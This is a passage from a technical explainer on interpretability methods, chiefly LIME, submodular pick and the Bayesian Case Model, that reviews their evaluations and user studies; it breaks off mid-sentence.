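The first test measured faithfulness, meaning whether LIME's explanations included the words a model had really used. The test used a logistic regression and a decision tree, each trained to use no more than ten words for any one review, so that those words could be read off directly. LIME's explanations, which were also limited to ten words, contained on average more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees. Removing a single word from a tree's input often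 changes nothing, for example when another word is enough to produce the same answer.

The 90% is recall, the share of the words a model used that LIME found. If a tree used four words and LIME listed those four plus six irrelevant ones, recall would still be 100%. Recall also doesn't measure whether the weights have the right size or sign. Researchers can run this test only on models that people can already interpret, where LIME is least needed.

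The second test concerned trust in single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of all features untrustworthy, to stand in for features a user would recognize as irrelevant, such as leaked ID numbers. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features from the review changed it. The simulated user, which saw only the explanation, subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words listed there and distrusted the prediction if this changed the linear model's classification.

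The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the user's trusted predictions that were trustworthy. Recall, R, is the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100. The table gives averages over 100 runs for four common kinds of classifier. The Parzen method lists the words to which a smooth approximation of the whole model is most sensitive.

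| Reviews and classifier | Random words | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbors | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbors | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
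| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME came first in every row. Its lead over Parzen was smallest, about two points, for the random forests, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe as impossible to interpret. Greedy and random explanations scored low partly because they were judged by a harsher rule. They carry no weights, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction whenever any untrustworthy word appeared in the list. Ten randomly chosen words include at least one untrustworthy word about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so a user given random explanations distrusted almost every prediction.

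A simulated user knows exactly which words to distrust and makes no arithmetic errors, but a doctor has to recognize which words are suspicious and may be persuaded by a list of sensible-looking words even when the prediction is wrong. The test would not detect that mistake, because it counts a prediction as trustworthy if it doesn't depend on the features declared untrustworthy, whether or not it is correct. The results show that LIME's weights contain the information a careful reader would need to discount known bad features. They don't show whether real readers use that information, and Ribeiro and colleagues went on to run experiments with people.

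### When a short list of weights can't be faithful

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. One is that the human-readable version of the input may leave out what the model uses. Suppose a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro." The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of patches can't express it. A model that recognized a particular hospital by the overall brightness of its X-rays would pose the same problem.

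The other limit is that a model may be strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, and then no short linear explanation is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear model reproduces. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems and uses R² this way for each case. LIME worked well for neural networks that detect faults but badly for one that predicts a building's energy use, because the effect of building type in that network was highly non-linear.

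A low R² is a good reason to ignore an explanation, but an explanation with a high R² can still be incomplete. In the example with "chest" and "pain," the weighted R² is 0.91 because the linear model closely matches the original model's predictions on the three versions with most of the weight. The score doesn't measure whether the words act together or separately.

A faithful weight can still mislead an expert, as with vaccination and flu risk. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME may give importance to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help the model cancel out noise in another input. For instance, a model might estimate fever from skin temperature and subtract an amount to correct for room temperature. LIME would correctly show that room temperature lowers the estimate, but a doctor might wrongly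 conclude that the model treats a warm room as evidence of health.

### Why explanations vary between runs

LIME removes words at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, makes every run repeat the same arbitrary sample but doesn't make that sample any better.

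In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs. They generated artificial data with eight features, using a decision tree that split the cases into six groups. Within each group, three features determined the correct label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the top three features each time. Different runs could select different features. In several groups, LIME mostly picked the features that split the data into groups and missed those that determined the label within the group, which a local explanation should find.

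The reason is that, for tables of numbers, LIME creates artificial cases around the real one and by default spreads them about as widely as the training data. When Zhang and colleagues made the spread ten times smaller for one group, LIME identified the three features that mattered there. How local the explanation is therefore depends on a setting that a doctor would probably never see. One weakness of the experiment is that it compares LIME with the rules behind the data, while LIME explains the forest, which may have learned those rules imperfectly. The result with the smaller spread suggests that the forest had learned them in at least that group.

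Zhang and colleagues also found stable explanations. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offenses, days in jail, race and age. For one text classifier, LIME chose consistent and relevant words in one document but uninformative words in another. Zhang and colleagues count this difference as a further source of uncertainty. LIME may not have caused it, though, since the classifier may have relied on uninformative words.

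The kernel width causes a similar problem for text. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one explanation had a negative weight with a narrow kernel and a positive weight with a wider one, so it counted as evidence against the prediction or for it depending on the width. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

LIME's explanation of an image prediction depends on how the software divides the image into patches. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same image and scored how consistently it ranked the patches, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Quickshift, a method designed for natural photographs, scored only 0.43. Patches drawn around blocks of text scored 0.93, and a simple grid of 16 squares scored 0.98. Some of this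 gain came from having fewer patches, since consistency fell when they made the grid finer. Even the best arrangement had an average R² of only 0.57, so LIME's linear model missed much of the classifier's behavior.

The choice of patches also affected whether LIME could reveal a fault. Classifiers trained on this collection can exploit identification codes printed on the pages, which would be useless on other documents. Explanations are supposed to help experts find spurious correlations like this one. LIME exposed it when the patches followed the text, but the standard patches often obscured it.

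Medical users have started to work around the instability. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns clinical researchers that small changes in sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times for each example. Repetition shows how much random sampling changes the explanation, but it can't reveal errors caused by the settings, because all 20 runs use the same kernel width.

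### Altered inputs and models built to deceive

LIME also assumes that a model's response to an altered input reveals something about its response to the real one. Deleting words at random often leaves broken text, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad" (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, *LIME-LLM*, 2026). A model trained on normal sentences may respond unreliably to such fragments, and LIME fits its weights to those responses. Tables of numbers have a similar problem, because LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on one another (*Regional Explanations*, 2026). It could, for example, combine a child's age with an adult's weight.

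To fix this, Mihaila and colleagues have a large language model fill each gap with other words, so that every altered copy is a fluent sentence. The copies take more computation to produce, but the method uses only 20 for each explanation. They compared its weights with the words that people had marked as important in 150 short texts, 50 from each of three tasks. They scored the match by AUC, as for the pneumonia models, with marked and unmarked words in place of patients who died and patients who survived. In judging whether a text is positive or negative, their method scored 0.68, which they report as 34% better than LIME. That puts LIME at about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

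The comparison measures whether LIME's explanations agree with people, so the poor result doesn't show that they misrepresent the model. If a classifier relies on the word "Posting" to recognize atheists, an accurate explanation should list "Posting," which no human annotator would mark. Mihaila and colleagues used only texts that their classifier had labeled correctly, which makes it more likely that the model and people used the same words but doesn't ensure it. An explanation that always looked reasonable would mislead an expert who wants to find out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons.

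*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can also exploit LIME's dependence on artificial inputs to hide bias. The developer builds a model that makes biased decisions about real people but behaves differently on artificial inputs, so LIME attributes the biased decisions to harmless features. SHAP, a related method that uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features, has the same weakness because it also relies largely on artificial inputs.

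Someone has to build such a model on purpose, so the finding matters more to an inspector checking a supplier's product than to a doctor using LIME on a hospital's own model. A list of harmless reasons doesn't prove that the product is fair, so the inspector would also need to compare its decisions on real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defense against this kind of deception.

### Repairs and recent tests

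Knab and colleagues list 48 techniques that modify LIME or build on it, and sort the problems these address into five kinds: explanations that aren't local enough, poor imitation of the model, output that is hard to read, instability, and slow computation. DLIME replaces the random copies with real training cases that resemble the case being explained. S-LIME estimates how many copies it needs for a stable result, and OptiLIME chooses the kernel width by balancing stability against fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a kind of decision tree, which can follow a non-linear boundary more closely.

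LIME's inventors published an alternative in 2018 called Anchors, which gives rules instead of weights, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad,' the model calls it positive." In the two-word example, a rule that required both "chest" and "pain" would show the doctor that the words matter together, but unlike LIME's weights, it would not show how much each one changes the probability.

It is hard to say which of these repairs work best, because there is no agreed standard for evaluating them. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the techniques, so many papers compare a new version only with the original LIME. Researchers also often choose measures that favor their own contribution.

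A common way to test an explanation method such as LIME is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did this for six models that predict how companies ship goods. Removing LIME's top five features changed 17.8% of the predictions, compared with 22.5% for SHAP's top five and 5.2% for five random features. The advantage over random removal remained when the researchers repeated the test with every yes-or-no feature kept at a possible value.

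*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared explanation methods on text models, including one that identifies medical emergencies. LIME and two versions of SHAP consistently identified influential words better than a method that removes one word at a time, which agrees with the 2016 result for the greedy method. The differences among LIME and the two SHAP versions were small.

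These results show that LIME's rankings contain real information about the model, but not that every explanation is good. The quality varies a lot with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a rank-based faithfulness score on which random weights would get about 0. LIME scored 0.71 on California house prices but only 0.31 on wine quality. SHAP showed a similar drop, from 0.63 to 0.29, so the data set affected the scores much more than the choice of method did. Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

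LIME's weakest recent results come from computer security. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested explanations of models that detect attacks on computer networks. For a neural network, LIME's weights had a correlation of 0.28 with the measured effect of replacing each feature with its average, compared with 0.63 for SHAP. A version of LIME adapted to network protocols did worse, at −0.07.

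The same study ran each explanation method repeatedly and measured the overlap between the lists of top features, where 1 means identical lists. For the neural network, LIME averaged 0.63 over four data sets and SHAP averaged 1.00. LIME's lists were identical every time on two of the data sets, so its overlap on the other two must have averaged about 0.26. An analyst who had checked LIME only on one of the first two would not have known how unstable it was on the others.

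## Judging a whole model from a few explained cases

A hospital committee deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how it behaves on patients in general, but LIME explains only one prediction at a time, and no committee will read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose showing people a small selection of explained cases that together represent the model. The budget, B, is the number of cases a person has time to read. They call their method for choosing the cases *submodular pick*.

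### How submodular pick chooses the cases

The method starts by running LIME on every available case and entering the results in a table, W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as a word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, or zero if the explanation doesn't include that feature.

Every word then gets an importance score:

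Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all cases, so a word that helps explain many predictions scores higher than one that helps explain few. The square root narrows the difference. If all weights are equal, a word that appears in 100 explanations scores ten times as high as a word that appears in one.

The coverage of a selection V is the total score of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

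c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[some case i in V has Wᵢⱼ > 0] · Iⱼ

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each word counts only once, so an explanation adds nothing if it only repeats words the reader has already seen.

The aim is to find the set of B cases with the highest coverage. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose ten reviews from 1,600. The problem is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best selection. Submodular pick instead builds a selection greedily, adding whichever case raises coverage most until it has B cases.

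Suppose there are four documents, the budget is two, and every word in an explanation has a weight of 1. Word b appears in three explanations and scores √3, or 1.732. Words a and c appear in two each and score √2, or 1.414. Word d appears in one and scores 1.

| Document | Words in its explanation | Coverage on its own | Coverage it adds once document 2 is in the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 3.15 | 0 |
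| 2 | a, b, c | 4.56 | already selected |
| 3 | b, c | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | d | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The procedure picks document 2 first. It then picks document 4, which has the lowest coverage on its own but is the only one that adds a new word, d, and the total rises to 5.56. If the procedure had taken the two documents with the highest individual coverage, the reader would not have seen d. Two documents picked at random would include document 4 only half the time.

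Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set of documents. If three documents contain the words {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, and the budget is two documents, greedy selection picks the middle one first and ends with a coverage of 3.83. The two outer documents would have covered all four words, for a coverage of 4.83.

The procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, because coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a case never adds more to a selection than it would have added to a smaller part of that selection. Call the best possible coverage OPT, and suppose the procedure has reached coverage c. Adding all B cases of the best selection would raise coverage by at least OPT − c, so at least one of them would raise it by (OPT − c)/B or more on its own. The procedure always adds the case that raises coverage most, so each step closes at least 1/B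 of the remaining gap. After B steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ × OPT, which is always less than OPT/e. For a budget of two, the procedure reaches at least 75% of the best possible coverage, and in the three-document example it reaches 79%.

This guarantee covers only coverage, which is a rough proxy for what a committee needs to know. A word counts as fully covered even if its weight in the chosen explanation is tiny. Because W ignores signs, a word that raises one prediction and lowers another counts as covered once either case is shown. A feature that matters for only a few patients gets a low score, so if the pneumonia network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death, a small budget could easily have left out every pregnant patient.

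Submodular pick also needs an explanation of every case before it can choose any. At LIME's 2016 speeds, explaining 1,600 reviews would take up to 80 minutes, and explaining 1,600 photographs would take about 11 days. With photographs, the columns of W also have no shared meaning, because the patches in one picture don't correspond to the patches in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as color but did not develop the idea.

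### Generalizing from a few explanations

Readers have to generalize even from well-chosen cases. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, tested how reliable such generalizations are, using a language model that predicts whether movie reviews are positive. The model was right for 97.6% of positive inputs. In one review, the explanation method SHAP gave "memorable" a weight of 0.48 and "for" a weight close to zero. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words have large weights and that function words such as "for" don't matter.

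Zhou and colleagues turned both conclusions into rules and checked them on other reviews. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" have a weight of at least 0.48 held for only 3.1% of those words. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is almost uninformative. The rule that function words have weights between −0.05 and 0.05 held 64% of the time.

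The 3.1% figure somewhat overstates the problem, since few readers would expect 0.48 to be an exact minimum. The result for function words is more worrying, because a reader who concluded that the model ignores them would be wrong about more than a third of them, even if the original explanation was correct. Zhou and colleagues recommend stating such a conclusion as a precise rule and counting how often it holds, just as people measure accuracy on many cases instead of one.

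Developers have nevertheless used submodular pick to check models for public services. *Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (2020) applied it to a fifth of the training and validation data. The summary showed that not receiving a housing subsidy pushed the model toward predicting chronic homelessness, which agreed with earlier research. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can also depend on a bad feature that the summary leaves out.

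### A simulated choice between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested submodular pick with simulated users who had to choose between two models. They added ten artificial words to the book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. If the classes are the same size, a review containing one of these words has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the class where the word is more common. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes, so it no longer helped predict the class.

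They then trained random forests of 30 trees until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A user therefore couldn't tell from validation accuracy which forest was better. The simulated user looked at B explanations from each forest and marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy. It then counted the validation predictions that depended on the marked words and chose the forest with fewer.

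Over 800 runs, the user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy explanation method, whether the cases were chosen at random or by submodular pick. LIME with submodular pick did best, and its advantage over LIME with random cases was largest when the user saw only a few cases. The Parzen method was barely better than guessing.

The experiment supports submodular pick as a way to reveal suspicious features quickly. But the simulated user, which again recognized every bad word it saw, also used the marked words to assess the whole validation set, not only the B cases. A person looking at six explanations on a screen can't do that calculation.

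### Crowd workers choose between two newsgroup classifiers

The first experiment with people used the posts about atheism and Christianity from 20 newsgroups, a standard collection. The collection's main flaw is that the posts still have their email headers. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's inventors, reports that "posting," a word from the header, appears in 21.6% of the training examples but only twice in posts about Christianity. The held-out posts have the same pattern. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

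They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of these clues removed. To test how well the classifiers would work elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages about each topic.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier, which was only about seven points better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each worker saw six documents, with explanations of up to six words from both classifiers side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real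 world. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the documents came from either random or submodular pick, with 100 participants for each of the four combinations.

All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. Participants did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better when submodular pick chose the cases than when they were chosen at random. Most said they chose the classifier whose words had more to do with the topic.

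The comparison between methods is informative, but every group saw some kind of explanation, and none saw only the documents and predictions. *Two4Two* (2021) lists the work of Ribeiro and colleagues among many studies that show a method can work but don't compare it with a baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people examined many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. That suggests the explanations helped, though the earlier participants had a different task.

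A hospital also faces a harder decision than these workers did. They had to choose one of two classifiers, which they could do without knowing how good either one was. The better one was still wrong about 31% of the web pages, which might be unacceptable in practice.

The faults were also easy to recognize, since anyone can see that "posting" has nothing to do with atheism. In contrast, a history of asthma is a sensible thing for a pneumonia model to consider, so a doctor would have to notice that its weight had the wrong sign.

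### Crowd workers delete misleading words

In the next experiment, other crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier by deleting words. Each worker saw ten documents with ten explanatory words each and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore. Ten people did this first, and the researchers trained one new classifier per person, without the words that person had marked. They then showed each of these ten classifiers to five more people, which produced 50 new classifiers, and repeated the step to produce 250.

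Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. A round took workers 3.6 minutes on average, so a path through all three rounds took just under 11 minutes. Submodular pick again did better than picking cases at random. Some of the first ten workers chose words poorly, but later workers made up for it, and the classifiers differed less in accuracy with each round.

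People deleted an average of 200 words along each path with submodular pick and 157 with random cases. One likely reason is that random cases repeat more words. Three rounds could show at most 300 different words, so people using submodular pick deleted at least two-thirds of the words they saw. They largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

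This is stronger evidence than the choice between two classifiers because it measures whether people's judgments improved the model, not just whether they preferred the right one. It is also a rare case of people without technical skills passing information to a model. But deleting a word is a crude correction. It works for "posting," but a doctor would want a pneumonia model to keep asthma as an input and treat it differently, which requires other ways of correcting a model.

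The experiment had no comparison group that deleted words from a plain list, such as the most common words in each class. Such a list would also have included "posting", so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from explaining predictions.

### The husky and the wolf

The most famous of the three experiments used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

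The researchers showed 27 people with graduate-level training in machine learning ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, explained why, and guessed how it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers to determine who had mentioned snow or the background.

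| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations evidently helped people find the pattern. Twelve had already suspected it from the two mistakes, but all twelve also had other theories, and people were much more certain after seeing the explanations.

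The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the experiment included only a bad classifier, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. If explanations had also reduced the number of participants who trusted a good classifier, say from 20 to 13, they would have made people more suspicious of both classifiers without helping them tell the good one from the bad one. Participants also answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, so some may have changed their minds because they had longer to think or sensed that something was wrong.

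The choice of participants also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who already understood spurious correlations and how models generalize, because the task required it. Domain experts usually know their subject well but know less about machine learning. A radiologist knows far more about lungs than these participants knew about wolves, but might not realize that a classifier can be right eight times out of ten by relying on the background of the image.

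### Later tests with better comparisons

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly, Been Kim and colleagues (2020) added the missing comparison with a good model. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs for recognizing animals. The participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps of the areas that had influenced those predictions, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. Some of the models were sound and others had faults, including one that relied on the background.

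With two of the three kinds of heat map, the median rating was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the one that relied on the background. This is evidence that people can tell good models from bad ones and don't just become suspicious of them all. But with the third kind, both models had a median of 3. Some people recommended the faulty model even though most participants said its heat maps did not highlight what they had expected.

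Participants were firmer about a model trained on wrongly labeled pictures, which received medians of 1, 2 and 1. They said they had relied mostly on its visibly wrong predictions, not on the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people mainly used predicted labels to recognize defective models. Checking labels this way would be little help to a doctor, who needs the model because the correct diagnosis isn't yet known.

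*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky experiment with a stricter design. Each of the 242 crowd workers was in only one group. Some saw no explanations, some saw heat maps from one of six methods, and a control group saw sham heat maps that depended only on the picture, not the classifier. The researchers measured whether people could predict the classifier's answers on new pictures without explanations, rather than asking about trust. The classifier was wrong about half the pictures, so people who just named the animal they saw would have predicted its answers correctly only half the time.

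After three short rounds of training, people who had seen no explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, and the sham group predicted 61.4%. People who saw heat maps from Grad-CAM, the best method, predicted 84.1%. Two other methods produced a statistically significant improvement over the three rounds. One was Occlusion, which, like LIME, hides parts of a picture and records how the output changes. LIME itself was not among the six methods tested. The result therefore confirms that explanations can reveal a background bias, and that the benefit doesn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

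Colin and colleagues infer from the sham group's lower scores that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their data support this only weakly, because in a parallel experiment on telling two families of leaves apart, the sham group did slightly better in every round than the group with no explanations.

In another experiment, the classifier confused two species of fox, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or color made the difference. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf needs no further explanation, but maps of many medical images may leave the same kind of question open as those of the foxes. Two diseases can affect the same part of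 a lung, and a map that highlights it wouldn't show a radiologist how the model distinguishes them.

Explanations other than heat maps aren't necessarily more useful. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) compared two alternatives with a simple baseline by asking people which attributes a network used. One alternative showed what changes to a picture would change the network's output, and the other used examples of concepts the network had learned. According to Colin and colleagues, the study found neither useful.

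### When explanations raise trust in a bad model

In the husky experiment, explanations lowered trust in a model that deserved little. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that explanations can also raise trust in such a model, even among people who know the field. Their participants were 47 law students, 16 of whom reported in-depth knowledge of how American courts decide on bail and 31 some familiarity. The model predicted which defendants would flee or commit another crime if a judge released them on bail until their trial.

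The researchers showed the students 37 facts about defendants from a set of about 32,000 real bail cases and asked which ones a model should use. The students clearly opposed using race and gender, and they most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted. Its accuracy on held-out cases was 83%.

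They also built three explanations, each a short list of if-then rules that imitated the model's predictions almost perfectly but used different facts. In the main experiment, 41 of the 47 students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Included race and gender? | Included jail and court record? | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy the model |
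|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the facts students wanted | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between 10% and 70% is large. The researchers had told the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but this warning evidently didn't prevent the effect. The comparison group saw the true rules, and no group was left without rules, so the study can't show how much an explanation changes trust compared with no explanation.

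An explanation can agree with a model and still be misleading because facts about people are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the model predicts "risky" when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts "risky" when x₁ is at least zero. They agree on every case, but if x₂ is a forbidden fact and x₁ a permitted one, the explanation hides the model's use of x₂, which a lawyer would object to. In the bail data, rules that left out race and gender could still reproduce nearly all the predictions, because the other facts together carried enough information about both.

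These explanations summarized a whole model, whereas LIME explains single cases. LIME might have exposed this particular model, because it varies features separately and so could have changed a defendant's race while leaving everything else the same. A developer could defeat this, though, with the trick that Slack and colleagues demonstrated.

The law students and the crowd workers judged models in much the same way, by whether the features looked reasonable. This worked for the newsgroup classifiers because LIME did not select words for looking reasonable, but it failed for the bail model because the researchers had selected explanations to match what the students wanted to see. Domain knowledge helps people recognize a bad feature that an explanation shows, but it can't help them notice one that the explanation leaves out. A hospital that buys a model should therefore find out who produced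 the explanations and how they chose the cases, and preferably choose some cases itself.

None of the people in these experiments was a professional deciding a real case. The law students came closest, but they had unlimited time, no defendant in front of them and no responsibility for the outcome. A judge might examine the model more carefully, or might be too busy to examine it at all.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tried one remedy with the six remaining students, who could request different explanations of the model, for example of how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model.

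## A model that experts can correct through examples: the interactive Bayesian Case Model

Kim's interactive Bayesian Case Model lets a person correct it by pointing to an example that typifies a group and marking the features that make it typical. The program describes its own results in the same way. A teacher can make these corrections without knowing what a weight or a probability distribution is. They are also more natural than the corrections made to the newsgroup classifier a year later, when crowd workers could only tell it to ignore words.

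The model does *clustering*, sorting items into groups without being given the correct answers. A teacher with several hundred homework solutions might use it to find out which approaches the students took. An expert's help is especially useful in clustering because several groupings may fit the data equally well. The 2015 technical report by Kim and colleagues gives the example of a shop that wants to match customers with sales staff. Grouping customers by what they buy might fit the purchase records as well as grouping them by region. If the company already organizes its sales teams by region, the regional grouping is cheaper to act on, but the purchase records don't show how the teams are organized.

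### Groups described by a prototype and a subspace

In the Bayesian Case Model (BCM), the 2014 version without interaction, Kim and colleagues describe each group by a *prototype*, a real item from the data that represents the group, and a *subspace*, the few features that define the group. When they applied BCM to recipes, the prototype of one group was a generic chili recipe with ten ingredients. The subspace consisted of three of them: beer, chili powder and tomato. The other seven, such as salt and onion, can vary within the group.

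BCM uses a subspace because a good example doesn't have to resemble the new case in every way. Someone who likes the same horror films as you is a good guide to horror films, even if you disagree about cartoons. The absence of a feature can matter too. In a collection of handwritten digits, BCM marked blank areas of the image as important. A lack of ink on the left, for instance, helps to distinguish a 7 from a 9, which has a loop there.

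The usual alternative to BCM in 2014 was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that describes each group by the probability of every feature value. People normally see only the most probable values, such as a list of ten ingredients. Kim and colleagues compared LDA with BCM on 240 artificial smiley faces. One group consisted mostly of green, square faces with varied eyes and mouths. A full LDA description of this group requires a separate probability distribution for each feature, whereas BCM describes the group with one green, square face and a note that color and shape matter.

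BCM also uses the prototype and subspace to form the groups, so unlike LIME's weights, they can't be a poor approximation of the model. They still describe each group incompletely, because they don't show how closely its other members resemble the prototype.

### Why examples might suit skilled decision-makers

Kim and colleagues chose examples because of research on how experienced people make decisions. Studies of the fire service found that skilled decision-makers match a new situation to a typical one in which they know what usually works, a process psychologists call recognition-primed decision making. Case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, imitates this process by storing solved problems and retrieving those that resemble a new one. However, it needs a solution for every stored case and doesn't discover groups in the data by itself. BCM adds the ability to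 discover those groups.

Kim and colleagues also cite research in which people had more confidence in a program's solution when they saw it with a similar past case than when they saw it alone or with the rule behind it. This is a benefit only if the solution is good, because extra confidence in a wrong one would lead to over-reliance.

The fire service studies support the use of examples only indirectly. Fire officers draw on fires they remember, along with everything they noticed at the time. But a BCM prototype is a record that a program has picked from a data set, and the expert may never have seen it. A doctor might find the program's "typical" patient quite unusual. In the interactive version, the doctor could replace that patient with a better example.

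### How the model decides which features matter

BCM starts from a random grouping and improves it by Gibbs sampling, a method that repeatedly draws a new value for one unknown while holding the others fixed. The unknowns are the group assignments, the prototypes and the important features.

Take the question of whether chili powder is important to a group of recipes. For each possible value v of a feature j (here, "contains chili powder" and "doesn't"), group s starts with an imaginary count of items:

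g(v) = λ(1 + c · 1[ωₛⱼ = 1 and pₛⱼ = v])

Here ωₛⱼ is 1 if the feature is important to the group and 0 if it isn't, pₛⱼ is the prototype's value, and λ and c are constants. 1[…] means the same as in the coverage formula for submodular pick. Kim and colleagues used λ = 1 and c = 50 for the digits. With those settings, an unimportant feature starts with a count of 1 for each value. If chili powder is important and the prototype contains it, the starting counts are 51 for recipes with chili powder and 1 for recipes without. So treating a feature as important means assuming that nearly every member of the group shares the prototype's value.

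The model then compares that assumption with the recipes currently in the group. The odds that the feature is important are

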